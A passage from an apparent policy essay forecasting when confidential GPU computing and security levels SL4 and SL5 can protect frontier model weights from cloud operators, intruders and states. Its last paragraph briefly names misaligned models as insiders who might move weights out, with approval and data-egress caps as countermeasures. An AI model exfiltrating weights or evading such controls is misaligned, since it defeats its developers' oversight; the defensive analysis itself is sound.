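A cloud company has to buy compatible CPUs, install the right firmware and offer machines with confidential computing switched on. After the preview that IT-Online reported in April 2026, Google took about six months to make its confidential RTX PRO 6000 machines available to everyone. That was in addition to the time NVIDIA had taken.

Cloud companies want frontier developers as customers, and offering GPU confidential computing helps smaller cloud companies compete with better-known rivals. Tech Edition lists eleven providers adopting it, including CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Vultr. Amazon is not on the list, but it has its own isolation system and AI chips, so it has less reason to promote NVIDIA's.

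Providers also lose the ability to see what customers run on their machines. NVIDIA notes that providers distrust customers too, since a workload might contain malicious code or try to break out into the provider's systems. A provider that can't look inside a CVM will find this harder to notice. It may also struggle to diagnose faults, and unreliable machines are expensive for a company that rents them by the hour.

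A developer can move to another provider or insist on confidential computing mode in its contract. The threat to go elsewhere works best before the developer signs, because moving a frontier model between data centres takes time and spare GPUs may be hard to find.

Three industry bodies set many of the rules for how the parts work together. DMTF publishes SPDM, the protocol for proving a device's identity. PCI-SIG publishes the PCIe standards, including IDE and TDISP, which protect the link between CPU and GPU. The Open Compute Project runs the SAFE programme for firmware reviews.

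Standards bodies can't force a company to adopt a standard. Their members include the companies that would have to do the work, so a standard tends to reflect what the members can agree on. But standards do make requirements easier to enforce. If a developer asks every supplier for TDISP, it can compare their answers, which is harder if it asks for "secure GPU connections" and each supplier promises something different.

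### AI developers

The developers control the demand. They also control the serving software, the key broker and every other copy of the weights, so they could fix several weaknesses without waiting for a chipmaker.

A frontier developer could lose its lead if its model were stolen, but it pays for security every day and may never know whether that prevented a theft. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent for hardware safeguards in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulators required them and 20 percent with strong support from senior leaders. When tuned, confidential mode reduced output by 1 to 8 percent in NVIDIA's tests, so some developers would switch it on by choice and others only under pressure.

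*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies acting alone lack the incentive to pay for the highest level of security. It recommends a partnership with government but warns that government involvement has its own risks.

There is some sign of interest among security leaders at frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and several former security leaders from Google in their draft. The acknowledgement does not mean these people endorse the draft, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to follow it.

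### Governments

Governments can influence the date by buying the technology, writing standards or funding research. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

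The work is at an early stage. At a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints, which contain model weights, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data that moves through an AI cluster.

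IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, lists a security standard first among its four recommendations to Western governments. A voluntary standard has little effect on commercial developers, but it would matter much more if a government refused to buy AI services from data centres that did not meet it.

Some parts of SL5 may need direct government help. Thiergart and colleagues mention network encryptors certified by the National Security Agency, a programme of trusted chip factories, and background checks that private employers can't legally carry out. They leave open whether a company could vet its staff well enough without the government.

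A government also has reason to hesitate, because strict rules could slow domestic developers while foreign rivals continue, and because secure facilities compete with military ones for money and specialists. Developers can use both points to lobby against requirements.

### Estimates for SL4 and SL5

RAND named confidential computing as the main protection for weights at SL4 and thought it feasible in the near term. Later proposals have focused on SL5, so less information is available for SL4.

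For SL5, the published estimates fall between 2028 and about 2030. SecurityWeek read the RAND report as saying that suitable hardware could take five years, which would put it in 2029. *AI companies are not on track* also describes five years of research and development, with massive investment. The task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that decided at the end of 2029 would finish in mid-2030.

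In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were still finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker presented this as a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their level.

The task force's target looks optimistic for the chips. If NVIDIA had started a major three-year redesign when the draft appeared in March 2026, it would finish in March 2029. The H100's confidential mode became supported 14 to 16 months after the chip first went on sale, and a similar delay would push the date to mid-2030. The target is realistic only if NVIDIA started earlier or can meet the requirements with smaller changes. An earlier start is possible, since the draft lists chip providers among its contributors.

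Other parts of SL5 don't depend on the GPU. A developer could build an isolated network and limit the data leaving it without any new chip. Thiergart and colleagues intend this data limit to hold even if an attacker defeats every other defense, as long as the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs.

The first of three objections that go beyond the schedule is that no system can withstand a determined state. RAND partly accepts this, claiming only that SL5 could plausibly stop most operations by such states. None of the published levels is specific enough to test. A testable claim would give a probability and a period, such as an 80 percent chance of holding off a top-priority operation for two years.

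Another concerns how much the draft would hinder research. It confines each group of machines with access to the weights to a single building, and larger transfers between buildings have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, and they have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. Developers may be moving in the opposite direction, since Google advertises clusters of Rubin GPUs that span many sites.

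The last objection is that attackers can also steal a developer's methods. RAND reports that the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, reproducing today's model two years from now would take an eighth of the computing power it takes today. A rival that stole the methods could then reproduce the model without the weights. The trend also helps defenders, because weights protected for two years will have lost much of their value by the time anyone steals them.

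### Automated AI research may come first

The SL5 draft is meant for a developer close to automating its own research. Such a developer's best model may be worth more for the work it does inside the company than for the revenue it earns from customers, and other states would have a strong reason to steal it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Thiergart and colleagues also quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI may be one to two years from building its successor autonomously, which points to 2027 or 2028. Both companies raise money on expectations of progress.

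Forecasts from outside the companies vary widely. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which runs the underlying tests, evaluated a model in March 2026 and put its task length at 16 hours or more, at a 50 percent success rate. At that rate of doubling, seven more doublings from 16 hours would reach about 2,000 hours, or a working year, between July and October 2028.

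That calculation assumes the trend continues, and METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable. Completing a year-long task half the time is also not the same as running a research programme.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a slower forecast. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition requires a system to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI research could be automated well before then. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

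If OpenAI meets its target, the protection available in March 2028 will probably defend a rack against remote intruders but not against someone who can open the server. If the slower forecasts are right, chipmakers will have time for several new generations of chips.

Capable AI models could also change the hardware schedule, by finding firmware flaws before attackers do or by shortening chip design. They would also help thieves, including the less well-resourced attackers Nevo warns about in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Attackers may benefit first, because factories and construction are harder to speed up than software.

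### A date for each kind of attacker

The estimates in this table combine the delays above with judgements about what each attacker can do. They assume that the developer protects its other copies of the weights equally well.

| Attacker | What the developer is protecting | Estimated date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder or cloud administrator | A model that fits on eight GPUs | Since March 2026 | The key broker accepts only current firmware and approved CPUs |
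| Remote intruder or cloud administrator | A model spread over a rack | Early 2027 to August 2028 | Rubin's delay is no longer than Grace Blackwell's |
| Remote intruder or cloud administrator | Training across many racks | 2028 to 2033 | Network cards join the protected area |
| State group on a standard operation (SL4) | A rack in a guarded building | 2028 to 2030 | Guards make up for weak tamper protection |
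| Operator or thief who can open the server | Any model in an unguarded building | 2029 to 2033 | CPU makers commit to new memory encryption in early 2027 |
| Most capable states on a top-priority operation (SL5) | Any model in the developer's own secure facility | 2030 to 2034 | Chipmakers, developers and a government all start by early 2027 |

The first row describes what a careful developer can do with products already on sale. If a developer's broker doesn't check CPUs against an approved list, the broker could accept a forged report, so the developer lacks the protection regardless of the date.

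Training has the widest range of dates because it is unclear whether it needs new silicon. According to Tech Edition, NVIDIA says its networking software can provide end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second without using the host's CPU. That is half of what the network cards for one Rubin GPU can carry, and the announcement doesn't say whether the processor doing the encryption could safely read the GPU's protected memory. If the existing chips are sufficient, the feature could arrive through software in 2028. A new design would take one to four years from early 2027, and one or two more to become usable.

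The SL4 estimate adds 12 to 20 months of outside testing to the dates for a rack. It is more lenient than RAND's condition that the TEE itself withstand physical attack. Under that condition, the SL4 date would be the same as the date for an unguarded building.

That row uses the same calculation as new silicon for training. Its start date is optimistic because AMD has said it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. The date could move earlier if researchers find that Vera's memory encryption resists interposers.

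The SL5 row includes another year for testing and staff vetting. It ends later than the task force's target because the main chip changes are assumed not to have begun. Even then, a state might steal the weights by recruiting the right employee.

The table has no row for insiders, including misaligned models, because the timeline for protecting against them doesn't depend on better chips. Developers can start reducing those risks now by requiring several people to approve each release and by capping how much data leaves the building.
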